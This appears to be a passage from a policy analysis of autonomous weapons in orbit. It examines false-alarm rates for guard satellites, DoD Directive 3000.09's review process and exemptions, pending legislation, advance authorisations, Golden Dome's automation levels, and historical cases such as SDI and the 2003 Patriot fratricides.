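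The space chapter has its own chart of signs that might indicate a hostile act or hostile intent. The Pentagon withheld the chart but released its introduction, which states that the chart is "not meant to be a 'checklist'". Conventional software needs something very like a checklist. It can measure distance, speed and heat and compare them with those of earlier approaches, but a commander is supposed to weigh all the known facts, which in the 2005 chapters on ships and aircraft include intelligence and political circumstances. A guard satellite cut off from the ground has only the intelligence and political news loaded beforehand.

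Better software would help, but a second problem is that hostile approaches are rare. Suppose 5 of every 10,000 close approaches are hostile, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are real. If the guard fired at every alarm, it would attack about 100 harmless satellites to stop about 5 attackers.

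All the numbers are invented, but they show what matters most:

| Situation | Hostile approaches in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 5 | 1% | about 5 | about 100 | 5% |
| Peacetime, better detector | 5 | 0.01% | about 5 | about 1 | 83% |
| War | 500 | 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

If the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.01 per cent, about five in six alarms would be real. Requiring two detectors to agree, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would achieve this only if their mistakes were unrelated, since 1 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.01 per cent. A satellite with a stuck thruster would probably trigger a false alarm in both.

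Proving that a detector is this good would also be difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01 per cent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless approaches without a false alarm. Checking that it catches 99 per cent of attacks is even harder, because there are almost no real attacks to test it on. Engineers would have to rely on simulations and staged attacks, but a real attacker would try to disguise the attack.

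In the wartime row, the original detector does as well as the improved one does in peacetime, because more of the approaches are hostile. An alarm that justifies firing during a war could therefore be almost useless a month before the war starts, and someone has to judge whether wartime or peacetime conditions apply.

Even the peacetime detector is useful, because it could wake an officer 105 times, or move the satellite 105 times if there is enough fuel, without causing an attack. The Space Force accepts that highly automated systems in space already "filter or reduce" human decisions, and calls for detailed analysis of how and when people interact with them. It is safest to let a detector like this one trigger harmless actions and have a person decide whether to use weapons.

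### Warning zones

Warning zones are meant to make intent easier to judge. An operator would announce a distance around a satellite, say 50 km, and ask anyone planning to come closer to give notice. The operator would warn any craft that entered without notice. Ignoring the warning would be useful evidence of hostile intent, though entering the zone would not prove it.

Zones could reduce false alarms a lot. Suppose 95 per cent of the harmless visitors in the peacetime example gave notice and no attacker did. About 500 harmless approaches would remain along with the 5 hostile ones, and the original detector would raise about 10 alarms, half of them real. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because owners who have lost control of a satellite can't always give notice of where it is going, and those satellites are the most likely to look threatening. An attacker could also give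 notice and claim to be inspecting something.

Chang (2025), in *Playing by the Rules*, argues more broadly for agreed norms in space, because clear limits may benefit American forces more than they constrain them. Swope cites a precedent at sea, the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited what lower-level commanders could do on their own so that they wouldn't start a larger conflict. That agreement worked between ships whose captains could see and signal to each other, which most satellite operators cannot do.

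The zones would also have to suit the orbit. In low Earth orbit, a satellite meeting another nearly head-on at 14 km per second would cross a zone with a 50 km radius in about seven seconds, too fast for a warning to help. In geostationary orbit there would be time for a warning, but some operators keep several satellites in a slot roughly a tenth of a degree (about 74 km) wide. A zone there would need exceptions for satellites already inside it.

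No country can claim a piece of orbit, so a zone could only be a request for notice, with no right to shoot whatever crosses the line. Militaries might still be tempted to program the line into a guard satellite, because software can measure distance much more easily than intent. The United States would also have to decide whether to give notice before its own inspection satellites entered a Chinese zone. If it didn't, China could treat them as suspicious by the same standard the United States applied to others.

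## Which autonomous weapons need special approval before they are fielded?

A guard satellite that fires at whatever crosses a line 50 km away chooses its own targets, so US policy would class it as an autonomous weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, most such weapons must pass two reviews by senior Pentagon officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. But the directive's exemptions, read literally, would let the Pentagon field a fully automatic satellite jammer, and probably a supervised guard satellite that rams intruders, without either review.

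### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials conduct each review, and all three must approve. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the review before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers finish the preliminary design, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the review before fielding. A working group assembles the paperwork, but Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office that receives the requests, said the senior officials are "ultimately making the call", Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

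Before development, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intends, and that it accounts for the risk to everything else nearby when selecting targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the service must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and finish the legal review. It must also show that trained operators understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

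The Department of Defense requires tests to meet a standard that fits the consequences of a mistaken attack, but it sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewers judge what that standard is. This gives them a lot of discretion over a guard satellite whose software has never been used against a real attacker.

The timing of the fielding approval suits aircraft better than satellites. "Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Space Force could therefore launch an armed satellite as an experiment and seek fielding approval only when it wanted to use the satellite operationally. The satellite would already be in orbit, so the reviewers could demand new software but not a new radio or a better camera.

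An approved weapon needs new reviews if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, if the Pentagon had approved an autonomous interceptor for use against missiles, using it against satellites would presumably count as a substantial change of targets.

The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver doesn't remove the directive's other requirements, such as testing and human judgment. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a law that Congress passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

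Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been through the approval process. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of *lethal* autonomous weapons. A satellite jammer may not count as lethal, so the report could leave it out. People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether the American weapons now in orbit needed a review or went through one.

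### Approval to field is not permission to fire

The reviewers decide whether a type of weapon may enter service, but not whether anyone may use it on a particular day. They are not part of the chain of command that orders an attack.

Even if a guard satellite that can choose an intruder and ram it is approved, Space Command's commander would still need engagement authority, which for destroying a satellite reportedly stays with the president or the defence secretary. The rules of engagement would also have to allow the attack, and the directive itself requires commanders to follow those rules when using any weapon it covers.

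Even a commander with full authority to destroy a satellite may not do so using a weapon mode that needs senior review but hasn't had it. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing this, including when their own staff modify a weapon. If the Pentagon had fielded the guard as a semi-autonomous weapon, the commander couldn't let it start choosing targets just before a war unless the new use was exempt or someone obtained approval or a waiver.

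### What human judgment means in practice

Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", even if it is exempt from senior review. This doesn't mean manual control. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because its meaning can differ between domains of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Just Security reports that American diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague in 2016.

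The concrete requirements are mostly about preparation. Operators need training, a display that shows what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Commanders need to understand what it can and can't do. No provision requires human approval of each target, an unbroken radio link, or a minimum time to decide.

A commander who sets the area, the dates and the permitted weapon in March could therefore probably satisfy the directive for a shot the guard takes in May. The argument would be much weaker if the commander did not have a good idea of what would make the guard fire.

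### The exemptions, applied to orbit

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews if they have no mode intended for autonomous use. A jammer whose crew picks every satellite it jams is exempt for this reason. The other exemptions cover weapons that pick their own targets, and whether a weapon qualifies depends on the exact wording.

One exemption covers autonomous weapons "used to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". Materiel means equipment, so jamming an uncrewed satellite with radio noise seems to fit. Unlike the exemptions for defensive weapons, this one doesn't require an operator who can stop the weapon. An automatic jammer could therefore work through a list of satellites for weeks with nobody watching and still not need senior review.

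The exemption also covers a dazzling laser. As worded, it covers a laser that burns out a satellite's camera too, because the force is non-kinetic whether or not the damage lasts. It is odd that the exemption doesn't mention reversibility, which seems to matter a great deal in deciding who may order an attack.

The exemption may not cover satellite jammers. It applies only to uses that accord with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and a jammer built for electronic warfare may fall outside that directive. It is also unclear whether a weapon counts as non-lethal if its indirect effects can kill. Jamming a missile-warning satellite kills nobody by itself, but people may die if a warning doesn't arrive.

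Ramming is kinetic, so the guard satellite needs a different exemption. The best candidate covers operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". This would help only if a satellite counts as a vehicle, a word the directive doesn't define.

The glossary defines a "remotely operated platform" as an "air, land, surface, subsurface, or space platform" under the active control of someone who isn't on it. But the exemption refers to "vehicles and/or vessels" rather than "platforms", and a lawyer could argue that this wording was deliberate and covers only drone aircraft, trucks and boats. The exemption probably does include satellites, because engineers routinely call them space vehicles and it would be strange to exempt the defence of a drone boat but not of a satellite.

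If satellites do count as uncrewed vehicles, the exemption is broad. The exemption for crewed ships, aircraft and bases covers only "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. The one for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. A supervised guard could therefore be exempt from review even if it rammed a satellite that had taken 83 minutes to arrive.

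Space-based interceptors for Golden Dome face time-critical attacks, but the exemption for crewed sites fits them badly. It covers the defence of "installations with personnel", including by networked weapons based elsewhere. An interceptor over the Pacific that protects the whole United States is hard to call local defence, and 45 seconds after launch nobody can be sure whether the missile is heading for a base or a city. The exemption also requires a supervising operator, who has no real chance to stop a system that fires with no decision time. If the Pentagon pays for 30 seconds of decision time and has a person select each missile, the interceptor becomes semi-autonomous and does not need the senior reviews.

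The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its requirements for testing, human judgment and senior review do not apply to cyberattacks, though other Pentagon policies may. What counts as a cyberattack is also unclear in orbit, because a false command sent to a satellite by radio looks like both electronic warfare and a cyberattack.

The table assumes that each weapon selects its own targets and that its target is uncrewed.

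| Weapon | Senior review if an operator can stop it? | Senior review if nobody can stop it? | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic jammer | No | No | The exemption is stated. That it covers jamming a satellite is a strong inference |
| Dazzling laser | No | No | The exemption is stated. That it covers dazzling is a strong inference |
| Guard satellite that rams, in defence of another satellite | Probably not | Yes | "Probably not" is an inference that a satellite is a "vehicle". "Yes" follows from the text |
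| Space-based interceptor | Probably | Yes | "Probably" is an inference from "local defense" and "installations". "Yes" follows from the text |
| Cyberattack on a satellite | No, the directive does not apply | No, the directive does not apply | Stated, if the attack counts as a cyberspace capability |

The service developing a weapon apparently makes the first judgment about whether an exemption applies. It has to document that judgment and may ask the working group for advice. People who want the weapon are therefore likely to be the first to interpret an unclear word like "vehicles".

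### When the weapon loses contact

Under the 2012 version of the directive, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost contact, but this changes little for semi-autonomous weapons, because a weapon that picked new targets would no longer be semi-autonomous.

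A weapon must still complete each engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A guard satellite that has lost its link can't obtain that input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits.

Within the limits, it may carry on. Suppose a commander permits dazzling within 50 km of a communications satellite until 1 June, and the guard's link fails on 20 May. This rule wouldn't prevent the guard from dazzling an intruder on 25 May, but it would on 2 June. (A "geographic area" is an awkward idea for something that circles the Earth, so a distance from the protected satellite is the natural substitute.)

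Under the directive, jamming and degraded communications also count as possible causes of a "failure", and designers must minimise the consequences of failures. As defined, this only requires them to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. They explicitly don't have to achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A guard that always holds its fire when it loses communications would be safer, but the general rules don't require it.

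The supervised guard satellite that rams may face a stricter standard. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even "in the event of a weapon system failure". If jamming the link can cause a failure, a guard that keeps attacking while nobody can reach it arguably isn't supervised and would lose its exemption. The designer would need to add a second link that is hard to jam, or software that stops the guard from attacking when it loses contact. With that software, a guard in low orbit with one ground station couldn't attack for most of every orbit, because it would be out of contact. This is an inference from two definitions, and the Pentagon may read them differently.

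### The order to rewrite the directive

All of this describes the 2023 text, which may no longer be in force. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary until 3 September to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. A separate law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change what has changed and why, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

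The White House gives speed as its main reason, and the memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for relying on single suppliers, and argues that rivals are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, which the memorandum replaces, had burdened the military with "ideological mandates".

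That complaint is about a different document. The memorandum doesn't mention space or name any weapon that the directive's reviews delayed. It requires reliable, controllable AI systems and an updated directive that respects the chain of command. The Pentagon could comply by dropping a reviewer, widening an exemption, or changing very little.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also asked how the department would guard against adversaries manipulating hastily fielded weapons to cause such attacks, perhaps to get American forces expelled from an ally's territory.

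Most of the letter concerns weapons near people, but its point about manipulation also applies in orbit. An adversary could send a harmless satellite towards an American guard satellite to provoke an attack, then publish the tracking data. Allies could also object if an automatic jammer on their soil interfered with the wrong satellite.

### Changing a definition changes who gets reviewed

Just Security argues that the Pentagon should tighten its definitions without overhauling the directive. For example, it says the current categories don't clearly cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

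These definitions determine which weapons need senior review, so loosening one would have much the same effect as adding an exemption. At present, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" but not a whole class of targets. A guard instructed to attack "any satellite that comes within 50 km" is autonomous, because the instruction describes a condition and doesn't pick out a group. If a revised definition accepted such a condition, the same guard would become semi-autonomous. It would then need no senior review, even if it attacked by ramming, and the part of the directive about reviews wouldn't have to change.

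The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress, a problem that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

### The Coons-Reed bill

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed to put the reviews into law. Their Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while keeping human oversight. The under secretary for research and engineering would handle both reviews and consult the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the official most likely to ask what an attack on a satellite might lead to, would lose the power to refuse approval. Each approval would last three years.

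The bill would change several of the results in the table:

- **Jammers and lasers.** The bill has no exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. An autonomous jammer or laser would need review unless it qualified some other way, for instance as a supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle.
- **Interceptors.** Supervised weapons that stop time-critical attacks on equipment or people would be exempt wherever they are, because the words about local defence and installations are gone. The exemption would probably cover a Golden Dome interceptor that an operator could veto.
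- **Cyberattacks.** The exclusion would apply only to capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature", which would still cover most attacks on satellites.

The bill's general requirement for human judgment would not apply to the weapons it exempts, while the directive keeps that requirement for every weapon it covers. A separate clause in the bill would still forbid any autonomous weapon from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but destroying a missile with nobody aboard may not count as lethal force. The bill is therefore probably less strict about interceptors than the directive, even though it is meant to strengthen that policy.

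It also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. But the levels don't specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either one. They also fit space poorly. A guard satellite that rams the wrong satellite may kill nobody, which suggests Level 1, yet it could leave debris in orbit for years or start a war.

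A different provision would be stricter for satellites. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. That would be difficult for a guard satellite in low orbit that is in contact with its ground station for 10 minutes in every 90, unless its owner paid for relay satellites. A weapon could be deployed without continuous monitoring if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days.

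The Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft defence act in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

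The House draft dealt with software that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter more for space than another rule about weapons, since software on the ground may choose the satellite to attack while the weapon in orbit only carries out the command. Neither draft's provisions take effect unless they are kept in the final defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which was before the House in December 2026.

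## How can permission be given to a machine in advance?

A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon has to decide beforehand which attacks it may make. Sea mines are the simplest example. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule moored to the deep sea floor. It listened for enemy submarines with its own sonar and released the torpedo at any it recognised. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote that the risk of hitting something else was extremely low in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The sonar ignored surface ships, civilians had nothing at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

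A guard satellite in geostationary orbit has none of these advantages. It has many civilian neighbours, an attacker can look like one of them, and other operators don't know what will trigger it. So its commander has to write many more of the safeguards into the permission.

### Eight limits

A usable advance authorisation sets at least these limits:

- the type of target, including what the weapon must never attack
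- the region, such as a distance from the protected satellite
- the length of each engagement
- the permitted effect, such as dazzling a camera but not damaging it
- how confident the software must be before it acts
- the number of shots before a person has to look at the results
- an expiry date, after which the permission lapses unless someone renews it
- what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operators

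The US military has restricted its autonomous weapons mainly by target type, search area and duration, CNAS reports. Even with those limits, the Pentagon declined to field LOCAAS, a weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War that had done well in tests. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link would have let the weapon check with a person, but it would also have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

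A guard satellite may have to wait for months, so the short search times that kept older weapons safe don't suit it. The nearest substitute is a permission that expires quickly and someone keeps renewing, but after many renewals people may approve it without reading it.

Confidence is the hardest limit to set. Suppose that an action would work, that it prevents a loss *L* if the approaching satellite is hostile, and that it does harm *C* if the satellite is innocent. If *p* is the probability that the satellite is hostile, acting makes sense only when

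*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If wrongly ramming a satellite is ten times as bad as losing the satellite being guarded, *p* has to exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If wrongly dazzling one is only a fiftieth as bad as that loss, about 2 per cent is enough. In the earlier false-alarm example, about 5 per cent of alarms were real in peacetime and 84 per cent in war. With these invented costs, an alarm alone would justify dazzling at any time, but not ramming, even in war.

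The formula is only as reliable as the value of *C*, and nobody can calculate how bad it would be to start a war by mistake. Whoever chooses that value is making the most important judgment in the permission, possibly months before the weapon acts on it. Programmers can also mistake the "confidence" that recognition software reports for the probability that an object is hostile, when it usually measures how well the object matches a pattern.

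### A permission for the guard satellite

The table gives an invented example of such a permission. It follows the reported American practice of delegating authority for some attacks with reversible effects, while only the president or the defence secretary can authorise destruction.

| Action | Conditions | Limits | Who authorises it | Expires after | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
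| Evade | Any object on course to pass within 5 km | Move both satellites away from all known objects, within a fuel allowance | Crew commander | One year | Continue |
| Dazzle | Object within 50 km whose owner gave no notice and hasn't answered a warning, and which has followed two dodges | Low power, ten minutes at a time, three times | Space Command's commander, through a colonel who switches it on | Seven days | Continue for six hours if the crew had already confirmed that nobody answered, otherwise stop |
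| Burn out the camera | As for dazzling, plus intelligence that the object is armed | One satellite, named beforehand | Defence secretary | 24 hours | Stop |
| Ram | A person has confirmed an attack | One attempt | President or defence secretary, at the time | The end of the incident | Never |

The last row requires someone to approve the ramming when it happens, so it is not an advance authorisation. Dazzling is capped at three attempts because software that misjudges one satellite will probably misjudge the next in the same way. After the third attempt, a person has to find out what is going on.

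### A real attack

Suppose a hostile satellite appears 50 km away, closing at 10 metres per second. The guard satellite's software moves both the guard and the satellite it protects aside twice, and the hostile satellite follows each time. After half an hour, it is 32 km away. The crew has sent a warning to its presumed owner and received no answer, so the guard starts dazzling its sensors.

The attacker also carries a small radar, so dazzling does not stop it, and only ramming can stop it now. To hit the attacker 5 km from the communications satellite, a guard flying at 10 metres per second has to leave about 36 minutes after the dazzling began (treating the paths as straight lines). That should be long enough to reach the defence secretary. By then the attacker has followed two dodges and has not answered a warning, which suggests an attack but does not prove one. The proof comes when the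 attacker fires a projectile from a kilometre away, ten seconds before it would hit the communications satellite.

The permission works fairly well here. Dodging produced some evidence, and a person with the right authority had time to use it. But an attacker who had read the table would jam the guard's link first. The guard then couldn't receive word of whether the owner had answered, which it needs before it can dazzle, or an order to ram. It would keep dodging until it used up its fuel allowance.

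### A malfunctioning visitor

Now suppose the stranger is a servicing craft on its way to refuel a neighbouring satellite. Its radio has failed, and its docking software has locked on to the communications satellite by mistake, so it follows every dodge. Its owner gave notice of a visit to the neighbour but not to this satellite. The crew's warning reaches a small company on a Sunday, when nobody is checking the inbox.

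The visitor meets every condition for dazzling, so the guard dazzles it. But the visitor was using its camera to judge when to brake. Blinded, it coasts on and may hit the satellite that the guard was protecting. Dazzling was supposed to be the safe option because it is reversible, but here it could cause an irreversible collision.

A crew member could have prevented this by telephoning the company until someone picked up. The commander could require a person to speak to the owner before any dazzling, but that brings back human approval and makes the guard even easier to defeat by jamming.

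Changing the thresholds doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker and the visitor have the same track until the last kilometre. If the commander lets a guard that has lost contact ram anything that is still following after two dodges, it will stop the attacker but also destroy the visitor. Better sensors might tell them apart, for example by recognising the model of satellite. Otherwise the commander has to choose beforehand whether to risk destroying a visitor or letting an attacker through.

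### Golden Dome's dial

Golden Dome needs this kind of permission on a far larger scale. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told a missile-defence symposium in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. On 14 September, the day Troy Meink announced the American weapons in orbit, Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that operators can automate more of its work as the threat grows. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports both remarks.

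Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that the timelines require a command system that makes its decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

A single dial is too simple a description of the choice. Guetlein wants software to combine the sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, carry out the defence and assess the damage, and these jobs could have separate settings. For example, a person could decide once to defend against an attack and let software assign interceptors to missiles. A person would still decide whether to open fire, but wouldn't have to give hundreds of approvals in a minute. It isn't clear from the public statements whether the dial will allow this.

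The US Army has described a plan to list what human operators do at each terminal in its air-defence control centres, then define the data behind each function (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). This is a sensible starting point, because the list would at least show which human judgments a higher setting removes.

There is little public evidence about how well any of this works. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large Golden Dome tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein said that a test in autumn 2025 hit its target and proved that the approach to command and control was right, but he wouldn't give details (Defense Daily). A hit doesn't show that operators can switch between levels of automation in a crisis, or that they will know which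 level they are on.

The peacetime setting fits poorly with the programme's first priority. Guetlein wants a defence by 2028 against rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Such an attack would presumably come while the system was at its peacetime setting, and it might kill or cut off the people whose approval that setting requires.

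A deputy could approve a shot by ground-based interceptors that hit warheads in mid-flight, because an intercontinental missile's warheads coast through space for roughly 20 minutes. The window for hitting a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning, is only a couple of minutes. Interceptors meant for that window would be too late to stop a surprise attack unless they were already set to fire automatically or had a crew ready to approve within seconds. The 2028 system is supposed to rely on existing capabilities, so the problem may not arise until later, but the Space Force also wants to demonstrate space-based interceptors by that year.

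### Who turns the dial?

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no chain of command can handle thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein described "a slider without deciding who moves it". Nobody has said publicly who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which engagements the system would then carry out or reject. It is also unclear what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris, or if an adversary has worked out what moves the slider.

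In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't establish their intent. Faster software would not have helped, because nobody had the authority to act.

They propose writing and rehearsing rules for the machine in orbit well before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds because people wrote the rules beforehand and practised them against thousands of real launches. They also want the government's contracts to specify the software that links sensors to weapons as a separate component with open interfaces, and a neutral contractor to integrate it, so that no single company controls it.

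The call for written rules is sound, but the comparison with Israel is too favourable to Golden Dome. A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while an interceptor launched by mistake in orbit could destroy a rocket carrying someone's satellite. Golden Dome also won't have thousands of real attacks to practise on. The neutral contractor would solve a problem of commercial leverage, but the government would still have to name the person who adjusts the system's settings.

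If software can raise the setting, for instance after detecting five launches, the peacetime setting isn't really "100% human-in-the-loop", because a sensor error could take the humans out of the loop. It is safer for a named official, or a named deputy, to raise it on evidence from at least two different kinds of sensor. The higher setting should also expire after a few hours unless the official renews it. Otherwise a commander in a long crisis has a strong incentive to leave it high, because lowering it looks riskier.

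Uncertain funding could delay such rules. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no provision in the contracts awarded so far for the rule connecting sensor to weapon, or for testing it. They doubt that companies will pay for that work themselves while the programme's funding is in question. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed a deep cut to the $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

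### Why missile interceptors may threaten satellites

According to Defense Daily, the twelve companies in the Space Force's competition are working on interceptors for the boost phase of a missile's flight, the midcourse phase (when warheads coast through space) and the glide phase of missiles that manoeuvre in the atmosphere.

Midcourse interceptors are the most obvious threat to satellites. They are built to hit a coasting warhead, which is small, cold and possibly surrounded by decoys. A satellite in low orbit travels at a similar speed but is usually bigger, and its enemies can calculate its path days ahead, so it should generally be easier to hit. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed the satellite USA-193 with a surface-launched SM-3, which it had bought to stop ballistic missiles. Engineers changed the missile's software for the shot.

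A boost-phase interceptor might be less useful against satellites. It can find its target by the heat of the rocket exhaust, which a satellite doesn't produce, so the interceptor might need another sensor or guidance from the ground.

High orbits offer limited protection. An object in low orbit needs about 2.4 km per second of extra speed to climb to geostationary height, and an interceptor that has to cover several hundred kilometres in two minutes needs more than that. But the climb takes hours, and a weapon built to work for a few minutes may not have the batteries or guidance for it.

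One line of a midcourse interceptor's permission, the type of target, may therefore be what prevents its use as an anti-satellite weapon. An American officer can read that line, but a foreign government can't. Even if it could, an operator might change the line by radio the next day.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

American politicians argued about much of this in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a programme to stop Soviet missiles with weapons on the ground and in orbit. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials explained that a boost-phase defence might have to fire before anyone could consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that he himself hadn't.

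Congress responded with the defence authorisation act of December 1987, which barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let boost-phase defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The word "affirmative" appears to rule out a system that fires unless someone vetoes it. But the law didn't specify what level was appropriate or require a decision for each missile, so a general who released the whole constellation with one order would arguably have complied. If the provision still applies, it would allow most positions on Guetlein's dial, but not one where the system opens fire with no human release.

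David Parnas, a software specialist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust the system's software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Congress ordered its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the technology, and in 1988 the agency reported a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Supporters answered that a looser network of mostly independent parts would be easier to test and harder to break.

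Brilliant Pebbles, a missile-defence programme the Pentagon adopted in 1990, took advance authorisation furthest. It would have placed thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. Once people released the constellation, each interceptor would have found and attacked a missile without step-by-step instructions from the ground, so one human decision would have covered many attacks. The government cancelled the programme in 1993 without deploying any interceptors, so it shows that American planners were willing to accept such an arrangement, but not whether it would have worked.

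### Aegis and Patriot

The US Navy's Aegis ships and the Army's Patriot batteries, both in use since the 1980s, have automatic modes for air or missile raids too large for human operators to handle. CNAS notes that both can return quickly to human control, which is particularly important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both its crew died. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery also lacked its normal link to headquarters.

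The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A human was in the loop, but the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The rules for recognising such a missile covered types used worldwide, far more than Iraq was likely to have. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that false missile tracks had appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved apparently didn't realise that the order amounted to permission to fire, a mistake that Guetlein's dial could also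 produce.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that their crews needed more control. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. On those figures, roughly two of the eleven targets the Patriots engaged were friendly. The same rules might have looked reasonable in the war the planners expected.

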